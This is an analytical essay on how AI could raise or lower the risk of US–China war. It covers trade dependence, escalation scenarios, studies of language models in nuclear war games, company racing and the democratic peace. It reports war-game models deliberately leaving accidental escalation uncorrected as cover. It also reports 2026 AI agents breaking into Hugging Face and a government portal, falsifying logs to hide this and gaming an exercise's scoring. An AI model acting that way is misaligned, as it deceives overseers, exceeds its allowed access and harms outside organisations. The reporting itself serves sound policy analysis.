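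Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) says that expectations about future trade matter more than current trade. A dependent country has good reason to stay peaceful if it expects trade to continue, but it may fight if it expects to be cut off. Suppose a country would gain 100 from open trade, lose 60 if cut off, and lose 20 by going to war. It prefers peace only if it thinks trade has more than a 25% chance of staying open. A country that would lose only 10 from being cut off would never choose war for this reason.

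Copeland's theory suggests that export controls are most dangerous when the target country still depends on the restricted goods and expects its access to get worse. But this gives the country a reason to fight only if war could improve its access. If fighting would destroy the chip factories and raise the country's losses from war from 20 to 80, it would prefer peace even if it were certain to be cut off.

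Japan in 1941 is the usual example of controls that led to war. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon stopped Japan from buying American oil. The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, less if it fought, so its leaders believed they had to act soon. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began to seize South-East Asia, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

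Chip controls create less urgency than the oil embargo on Japan did. A navy that has burned its oil can't sail, but chips keep working for years, and China can make less advanced ones itself. Japan could also capture oilfields and repair them, and by 1943 the fields in the Indies were producing about three-quarters of their prewar output. A captured TSMC could not recover like that without foreign suppliers. Japan was already fighting a long war in China, too, and Washington wanted it to withdraw. The closest similarity is the fear that waiting would bring permanent weakness. Chip controls could create that fear if Beijing came to believe that American AI was about to become decisive.

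Europe in 1914 is the usual warning against relying on trade to prevent war, because Britain and Germany fought even though Britain was Germany's largest export market. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that the crisis began among countries with weaker economic ties, such as Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and that alliances then drew in the close trading partners. On their account, trade restrained some governments but could not stop a conflict that began between others.

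The comparison with 1914 fails for a different reason from the one with Japan. Serbia supplied nothing essential to Britain or Germany, so a war there did not immediately threaten either economy, whereas a war over Taiwan would stop the island's chip exports. Leaders in Washington and Beijing would know this from the first day, which gives them a stronger reason to avoid war than Europe's leaders had. But if a blockade began anyway, Taiwan's chip factories would lose power within weeks, leaving the United States less time to seek a settlement.

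## Could AI turn a crisis into a war nobody planned?

An invasion or blockade of Taiwan would begin with an order from Beijing, but a crisis can also grow into a war that neither government wanted. Inadvertent escalation happens when a government acts deliberately without realising that its rival will see the action as a major step towards war. Accidental escalation results from an event that no leader ordered, such as a missile flying off course.

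During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers nearly caused inadvertent escalation when they dropped practice depth charges to make Soviet submarines surface, not knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. By some accounts, one captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire. In March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

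### A collision in the South China Sea

Suppose an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate collide at night near Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese and Philippine vessels often confront each other. Twelve sailors die, and each captain blames the other. Something similar happened in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States said it was "very sorry". AI could ease or worsen such a crisis at several points.

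After the collision, both navies would watch for signs of an attack. AI could combine radar, radio and satellite data to show that the other fleet was only searching for survivors. It could also raise false alarms, as older systems did. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems from 1977 to 1984, nearly three a week. If officers had a one-in-10,000 chance of misjudging each alarm, the chance of at least one mistake over that period would have been about 11%. An AI filter that removed nine-tenths of the alarms would cut that to about 1%. But if officers trusted the filter so much that they had a one-in-500 chance of misjudging each remaining alarm, the overall chance would rise to about 21%.

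Each government would then have to decide whether the other ship had rammed on purpose. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing. An AI system that detected such a contradiction could save lives. But warships of nuclear powers have hardly ever fought each other, so a system would have few relevant examples to learn from and might still give a confident answer. If the American ship in the collision had been hunting submarines, Chinese officials might also see a threat to their nuclear deterrent.

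Staff officers would next list possible responses. AI could help calm the crisis by suggesting options that tired officers had overlooked, such as a joint search or an inquiry by a neutral country. It could also favour force, or give different advice each time somebody asked.

Meanwhile, ships and drones from both sides would crowd into the area. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which could engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In the South China Sea, a similar mistake could kill Chinese sailors before either government heard about it, and automated Chinese defences might fire back just as fast. But automation can also give a captain less reason to fire first, if he trusts his defences to stop the first missile.

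By morning, a fake video might show the American captain ordering his crew to ram the frigate. Public anger would make it harder for Chinese leaders to accept an apology. Kempkey and colleagues cite research warning that deepfakes (convincing fake videos or recordings) could fake a provocation, hide who was responsible and leave leaders less time to decide. Tools that record where genuine footage came from could help the two governments expose a fake, if both wanted to.

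War would probably require failures at several of these five points. If each had an independent 20% chance of failing, all five would fail in about one such collision in 3,000. If AI raised each chance to 30%, all five would fail in about one in 400. But the failures might not be independent. If one AI system supplied the warning, the interpretation and the list of options, a single error could make all three wrong, and officials might mistake the agreement among the three for confirmation.

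### Language models in simulated crises

Advice is the easiest of these to test because researchers can ask a language model what it would do. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a war game. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices.

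In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Payne tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender up to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time, and the side that had escalated more gained territory. A side that gained enough won outright. Otherwise the game ended after 40 turns or at an earlier deadline.

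Payne also included accidents. Any action at least as serious as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher. That count may overstate how often anyone fired a weapon, because two of the higher steps are threats against cities. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

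| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike | Times it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1 |

Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice the accident rule turned a lesser action into an attack on cities. In one case it had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". When a player's chosen action is already that severe, even one accident can lead to the most extreme outcomes. Models that had accidents didn't always try to correct the impression that they had escalated on purpose. Some reasoned that an accident would make them look bolder or provide cover for deliberate escalation.

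Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2 the most. In open-ended games, it typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening the enemy's cities. Its opponents failed to predict this. Gemini twice mentioned GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats just before GPT-5.2 escalated drastically.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. The games with deadlines included those in which a model's side faced a possible first strike or the overthrow of its government. Whoever was behind at the deadline lost, so a losing side gained nothing by holding back on the last turn. There were also few games. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.2's wins with and without them would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Real governments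 set deadlines, as Germany did in 1914 when it gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising, but they can extend them.

### Would a real leader get the same advice?

Payne's rules encouraged escalation, because the side that went further gained territory and nobody suffered the destruction. In one scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model responding to these rules might threaten nuclear war in the game and still give cautious advice elsewhere. Payne had no human players for comparison, but the political scientist Reid Pauly found in 2018 that officials and experts in American war games during the Cold War were usually very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that the models were more willing to use them than people would be, although the rules were different.

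In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight American and Chinese models without having them compete. They gave the models short descriptions of crises and asked them to choose from a fixed list of responses. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of answers from Baidu's ERNIE, the lowest share, and 23% from Zhipu's GLM, the highest. Most of these answers were threats. A version of Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

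Even a rate that low adds up over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear attack.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times on just 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be sensible, since a weak state may need to rely more on nuclear threats, or it might reflect what people have written about North Korea.

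A model's advice can also depend on the language of the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent with no risk of retaliation. When that country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models usually recommended it in every language tested. The study didn't test Chinese, but the result raises the possibility that American and Chinese officials would get different advice from the same model.

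Touchent's game deliberately left out moral considerations and made launching the winning move. It was also presented to the models as a board game, because several of them refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a real attack.

These experiments show that wording, language and chance can all change a model's advice. An adviser who asked one model one question, an hour before a deadline, would probably not notice that the advice could have been different. The experiments can't predict what advice a president would get from a model, or whether the president would follow it. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. All the models tested will also soon be out of date, if they aren't already.

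### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might give a machine more control over nuclear weapons to frighten its rivals. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in 2025 with surveys of British members of parliament and the public. They found that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system would carry it out, because leaders would be less able to change their minds.

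The same feature makes the threat more dangerous. Suppose an ordinary threat makes a rival give way 60% of the time and leads to nuclear war in 5% of the remaining cases. An automated threat might make the rival give way 80% of the time but lead to nuclear war in half of the remaining cases. It would succeed more often, but the overall risk of nuclear war would rise from 2% to 10%, even before counting false alarms.

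Surveys show what people think they would believe, but leaders may behave differently in a crisis. A leader might doubt that the automated system existed, or try to disable it before it could act. The finding is still worrying because it gives governments a reason to automate nuclear weapons even if they understand the danger.

### When an AI agent breaks into a foreign system

In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organizations' computers. The American broadcaster VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

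OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July. The company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the exercise was scored. An intelligence analyst investigating the attack would probably not have guessed that motive.

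Neither incident involved a rival government. Suppose an American company's agent entered a Chinese power company's network during a blockade of Taiwan. Investigators could be fairly sure a break-in was intentional if they traced it to a human hacker in the United States, but tracing it to an autonomous agent would not tell them whether anyone had ordered it. The American government might not know either, and could deny responsibility before learning that an American system had done it.

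Even an honest explanation would be hard to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway agent. The company could share its records, but this might expose its technology, and agents can falsify records. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government said it had misidentified the building, but many people in China never believed it.

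Chinese officials might retaliate even if they thought the intrusion was probably an accident. If ignoring a real attack would be ten times as bad as retaliating for an accident, retaliation would look better whenever the chance of a real attack was above about 9%. That chance would seem higher during a blockade, so an intrusion that officials might ignore in an ordinary week could lead them to retaliate.

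Real accidents would also make it easier for governments to pass off deliberate attacks as accidents, which would make the next honest explanation harder to believe. But uncertainty can help leaders who want to avoid war, because they can publicly accept an explanation they doubt, much as Washington and Moscow kept quiet about Soviet pilots in Korea. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could let one government explain before the other responded.

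### How a smaller war could draw in great powers

Great powers could also come into conflict through other countries' wars. Kempkey and colleagues describe how two of them might support opposite sides, send weapons and advisers, and then find it hard to abandon their allies. Their own forces might meet by accident. A clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could lead the Philippines to invoke its defence treaty with the United States. In Sudan's civil war, at least six foreign states have given material support, and a planned Russian naval base could bring Russian and American ships close together in the Red Sea.

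AI could make such wars harder to contain. An autonomous weapon might mistake a great power's ship for an enemy's, and sharing AI-supported intelligence could involve a patron more deeply in its ally's decisions. But supporting an ally can also let a great power avoid fighting directly. Russia, for example, used local forces in eastern Ukraine from 2014 and provoked a much larger confrontation with the West when it invaded openly in 2022.

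The main objection is that the Cold War included dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that governments managed a continuous danger, sometimes barely, because they had hours to decide, ways to talk to each other and some distance from the forces they supported. They worry that AI will weaken these protections. Korea supports their argument more than they allow. They treat it as a war that stopped short of great-power conflict, but American and Chinese forces fought each other there for more than two years.

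They estimate the danger by multiplying how often smaller wars occur, the chance that great powers join opposite sides, the chance that this leads towards direct conflict, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. They don't put numbers on the result, but as an illustration, one such war a year and chances of 30%, 5% and 10% would give a yearly risk of 0.15%. If AI raised the chance of moving towards direct conflict from 5% to 8%, and the chance that calming efforts fail from 10% to 20%, the yearly risk would more than triple, to 0.48%.

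Smaller wars could also raise the risk indirectly. In 2024, there were 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Ukraine and Russia have used their war to develop drones and targeting software, and Kempkey and colleagues say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now share military lessons. These developments might speed up an arms race between the great powers. They might also make war less tempting, since cheap drones have caused extremely heavy losses in armoured attacks in Ukraine.

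Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that AI will increase the danger from smaller wars than they are about the size of the increase, which they say may be small for proxy conflicts. They do not estimate the risk of war between great powers, so they can't say what share of it comes from smaller wars. Their argument also depends on advanced AI reaching smaller states and armed groups. They don't model how the different routes to war might overlap or reinforce one another.

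## Does it matter that companies, not governments, build the systems?

The bargaining model treats each country as a single player that controls its own strength. In the frontier AI rivalry, governments decide whether to use force, but private companies decide much of what gets built and how fast. Ian Bremmer, in *The Technopolar Moment*, argues that large technology companies now rival states for geopolitical influence, and that most analysis of American and Chinese technology is stuck in a "statist paradigm".

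Governments' promises to each other are harder to keep when companies build the systems. Suppose Washington promised Beijing that no American company would build a certain kind of system. If five companies could build it, and each had an independent 10% chance of evading the rule, the chance that at least one would evade it would be about 41%.

Companies can also want different things from their governments. *GPS-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models played 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by America's 2022 chip controls. Both American and Chinese chipmakers and AI developers favoured adjusting the controls, while China's government came to favour keeping them because they helped its case for self-reliance. When the players could form partnerships, they formed 77, but none were between American and Chinese players. Language models' role-play is weak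 evidence of what real companies would do, but the result suggests that shared interests may not be enough to make American and Chinese companies cooperate.

### How the two governments control their companies

Washington is mostly a customer of the AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Patell and Guest. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so military contracts give the government little financial power over the leading developers. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. American forces still used Anthropic's Claude to help choose targets in Iran in 2026.

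Washington can also stop a company within hours. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

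The US government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness it had seen was minor and that the government had helped test the safeguards before the launch. On 30 June the company announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this. According to Bove, Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

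The order affected allies as much as rivals. In response, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

The Chinese government influences AI companies through plans, finance and pressure. The Bank of China has announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI (about $140 billion), and officials have told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to reports cited by Amadori and colleagues. The government has also disciplined successful companies, forcing Alibaba to cancel the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group, according to 360info. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, which Nvidia denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS,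 2025) expected the summons to speed up China's move away from American hardware.

China's armed forces buy widely from the civilian sector. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They found that the military was seeking AI for every domain of warfare. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* describes a patent filing in which Beihang University used DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions.

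Even so, Beijing has not merged its developers into one national project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The US and Chinese governments can each stop a company that alarms them, but neither chooses most of what its companies research.

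### Racing between companies

Amadori and colleagues argue that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. But OpenAI's rush to beat Anthropic may look to the Chinese government much like a US effort to beat China.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how such a race can reduce safety. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would avoid a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much the team would mind losing, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

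Suppose company A is 0.2 ahead of company B in capability, both companies know this, and e is 0.5. If A chose perfect safety, B could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.8 to B, compared with 0.5 if A won, so B would choose that lower level. A can prevent this by reducing its own safety to 0.4. B would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more to it than letting A win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). A therefore wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

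The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, A could be perfectly safe. If e instead rose to 1 while A's lead stayed at 0.2, its safety level would fall to 0.2.

The most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%, because teams that learn they are close together take fewer safety precautions. Kreps's proposal for more openness between governments could therefore make the technology less safe.

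The model leaves out reasons for companies to be careful, such as lawsuits, regulation and customers who want reliable products. It also assumes that only one team can win, but several companies already sell similar systems. The model is about AI disasters rather than wars, but hurried testing could also raise the risk of war by causing more incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which a foreign government might mistake for an attack.

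### Lobbying for a race

Companies can also raise the risk by persuading governments that there is a contest to win. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, describes technology companies and investors as power brokers in the US–China rivalry. It traces how the industry has used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and weaker regulation. The Transformer article, by one of those co-authors, is based largely on the paper.

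Some of this lobbying was direct. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn that a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

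AI companies' claims about China were not always reliable. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

This is good evidence that companies promoted the race, but weaker evidence that they caused it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces that narrative largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China cannot overtake the United States, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The Biden administration's policy was closer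 to Anthropic's view and the Trump administration's is closer to Nvidia's, yet both administrations described China as the rival to beat. Lobbying may therefore influence how Washington competes with China more than whether it competes at all.

Transformer discloses a conflict of interest. Its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and also supported research groups that, according to the article, shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

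Talk of an AI race can affect politics in China too. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was in Shanghai when Washington published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a slogan aimed at American voters could weaken the people in Beijing who most favour caution.

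### When a company's progress looks like state power

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by an American company, and the match had no military purpose. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. They saw what private firms could do as "an extension of state capabilities".

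At least some Chinese military thinkers take AGI seriously, even though China's civilian AI plans may leave it out. According to Lawfare, some came to expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people could no longer keep up with the speed of machine warfare. In January 2025, two authors at China's National Defense University, one a former major general who designed the military's first large computer wargame, published an article on AGI and war, available in English as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*.

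Americans make the same inference about China. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report on Chinese AI, argues that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats Chinese models as instruments of political control and great-power competition.

The United States and China each have some grounds for seeing the other's AI companies as tied to the state. The Pentagon buys from American developers, the Chinese military uses DeepSeek, and the order of 12 June showed that Washington can decide who has access to a private company's models. But governments don't plan every advance. A company might release a new model in a particular week because a competitor was about to release one, or because it needed investors. If that happened during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials could mistake the timing for a deliberate threat from Washington and respond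 to it.

A company's progress can also strengthen its country's rival. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. An American company's advance may therefore shift the balance of power less than it first appears to, because the Chinese military gets some of the benefit.

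### How companies could lower the risk

Companies that sell abroad have a financial reason to oppose policies that would divide the world into two markets. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has resisted stronger export controls. American and Chinese developers also depend on shared suppliers such as TSMC, which a war could shut down. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that harsher American controls could lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

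Military suppliers, however, can profit from tension between states as long as it stops short of war. Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while urging the United States to dominate AI. Governments can also overrule exporters, and each time they do, foreign customers have more reason to buy from suppliers in their own countries. The June order lasted less than three weeks, but a foreign bank or ministry choosing an AI system now has to consider that the US government might cut off access.

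Published research and downloadable models could also reduce the risk by letting rivals learn from each other's work, which makes a lead more likely to be temporary. The bargaining model suggests that a temporary lead is less dangerous than a permanent one. But armed forces can use the same publications, and companies are unlikely to publish what gives them their biggest advantage. Openness would therefore help least with a sudden advance inside one company, which is the case strategists worry about most.

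Company leaders can also publicly support limits, which makes it harder for politicians to claim that any restraint would ruin the industry. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Such support is often conditional. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note. Beijing has already rejected calls to slow down. It is more likely to believe a company that accepts a cost to itself, such as delaying a profitable product, than one that asks only its competitors to wait.

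### Would a government takeover calm a rival?

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A full government takeover of the leading developers would go further, and it's unclear how Beijing would react.

China might be reassured by a government takeover of the American AI companies because Washington could then keep its promises more easily. Officials could slow the work, admit inspectors or stop a dangerous experiment without persuading five competing boards of directors. Patell and Guest discuss ways for the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, including rules on personnel and internal use. Most of these measures apply to the government, so a takeover would extend them to the people who build the systems. If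 Chinese officials already see American companies as part of the state, they would also have less reason to be shocked by a takeover.

If the US government took over the companies building frontier AI, Beijing would conclude that Washington considered AGI decisive. The takeover would probably bring more secrecy, fewer foreign staff and closer ties with the armed forces, which would make peaceful intentions harder to see. Chinese leaders who had treated AI as an economic technology might start a state project of their own. Control of the American systems would also pass to the winner of the next presidential election, whatever the previous president had promised.

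The Armstrong model covers part of this trade-off. If no team knows anyone's capability, and capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 as before, each team's safety level is 1/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is enmity. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 would each choose a safety level of 0.5. Two national projects with an enmity of 1 would choose the same level, so replacing the five companies with two national projects would improve safety only if enmity stayed below 2.5 times its earlier level. Losing to a foreign army is much worse than losing customers, so enmity could easily rise above that.

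A US government takeover of the AI companies meant to win the race would probably alarm Beijing more than reassure it. A takeover with a visible slowdown and inspections might reassure Beijing more than alarm it, but it would bind only one country, unlike the cartel of states and firms that some people have proposed. Washington may be able to get most of the benefits without owning the companies, since it has already shown that it can halt a release, and Anthropic has agreed to testing before release. Clear laws about when the government may intervene would give Beijing better evidence of American restraint than an order issued on a Friday evening and relaxed 18 days later.

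## How strong is the finding that democracies do not fight each other?

The bargaining model leaves out voters and legislatures as well as companies. Many political scientists think voters and legislatures explain why two democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states. China is not a democracy, so the finding doesn't directly cover its rivalry with the United States. Its implications for the two countries depend on how sound the finding is and what causes the peace between democracies.

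### A claim about pairs

The claim is that democracies rarely use force against each other and have almost never fought a full-scale war against each other. The evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general is much weaker. Maoz and Russett (1993), in *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986*, report that democracies are about as prone to conflict overall as other states, though some researchers find them somewhat more peaceful towards all states.

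In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a republic would hesitate to start a war if its citizens had to consent, because they would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. Russett, Oneal and Davis, in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, describe republican constitutions as one of three supports in Kant's plan, along with trade and international law. But the need for citizens' consent would make republics cautious towards every country, so it can't by itself explain a peace that exists only between democracies.

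The political scientist Michael Doyle revived the idea in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983). He compared a list of liberal states with a list of wars since 1816 and found no war between two securely liberal states. This challenged realism, which had long dominated the study of international politics (Ray, *Does Democracy Cause Peace?*, 1998). Realists expect states to respond to power and danger in much the same way, whatever their form of government. But most pairs of states don't fight in most years anyway, so Doyle's lists couldn't show how surprising the absence of war was.

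### Counting pairs and years

Later researchers made the comparison using dyad-years, in which each observation is one pair of states in one year. For each dyad-year, they recorded whether the two states had a militarised dispute, how democratic they were, whether they shared a border or an alliance, and how rich and strong they were. They then used regression to estimate how the chance of a dispute differs between pairs of democracies and otherwise similar pairs.

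Maoz and Russett studied 1946 to 1986, a period with roughly 265,000 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year). Most of these pairs were too weak and too far apart to fight, so the two researchers kept only the 36,162 dyad-years in which the states were neighbours, sometimes through a colony, or one was a major power. Disputes occurred in 714 of these, about 2%. Maoz and Russett scored governments from −100 to +100 and counted those at 30 or above as democracies. India, which suspended many civil rights in 1975, scored 27, slightly too low to count as a democracy.

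Russett's *Grasping the Democratic Peace* (1993) gives the simple counts for a slightly smaller set of dyad-years. The table sorts disputes by the most serious step either side took.

| | Both democracies | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dyad-years | 3,878 | 25,203 |
| Threat of force | 2 | 39 |
| Display of force | 4 | 116 |
| Use of force short of war | 8 | 513 |
| War | 0 | 32 |
| All disputes | 14 (0.4%) | 700 (2.8%) |

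Other pairs were nearly eight times as likely to have a dispute in a given year. Maoz and Russett found that democracy still reduced conflict when they allowed for wealth, economic growth, alliances, distance and relative power. They got similar results from a second dataset, of international crises, which is a useful check because it includes only 27% of the conflicts in the first.

Russett and Oneal extended the research back to 1885 in *Triangulating Peace*. As with trade, they judged each pair by the lower of its two democracy scores, because they assumed that the state with fewer restraints largely determines whether a quarrel turns violent. By their estimate, a pair of full democracies was less than half as likely to have a dispute in a given year as an average pair. The difference is smaller than in the table, partly because they attribute some of the peace to trade, alliances and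 other influences in their model.

### Could it be chance, or the Cold War?

David Spiro argued in *The Insignificance of the Liberal Peace* (1994) that wars are so rare, and democracies were so few for most of history, that the absence of war between them could easily be luck. This is a serious objection because a single large war can count many times in the table, as in Wallace's study of arms races. If each of the 32 dyad-years of war were independent, and pairs of democracies had fought at the same rate as other pairs, there would have been about five dyad-years of war between democracies, and the chance of having none would be under 1%. If the 32 dyad-years came from only ten independent wars, the expected number between democracies would be about 1.5, and the chance of none would be about 21%.

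Russett replied in 1995 that Spiro had weakened the evidence by testing one year at a time, because few pairs of states of any kind were at war in any given year. Disputes are also a much better test than wars. If democracies had had disputes with each other at the same rate as other pairs, there would have been about 108 dyad-years of such disputes instead of 14. Some of these dyad-years are not independent of each other, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

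Spiro also complained that researchers choose definitions of democracy that suit their theory. Several wars are possible exceptions to the finding. Spain had elections and a parliament when it fought the United States in 1898, and democratic Finland was formally at war with Britain in the Second World War, though the two barely fought. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought at Kargil in 1999, but Pakistan's army planned the operation, and how much the prime minister knew is disputed. There are good reasons for excluding each case, but together they make it safer to say that democracies rarely fight each other than that they never do.

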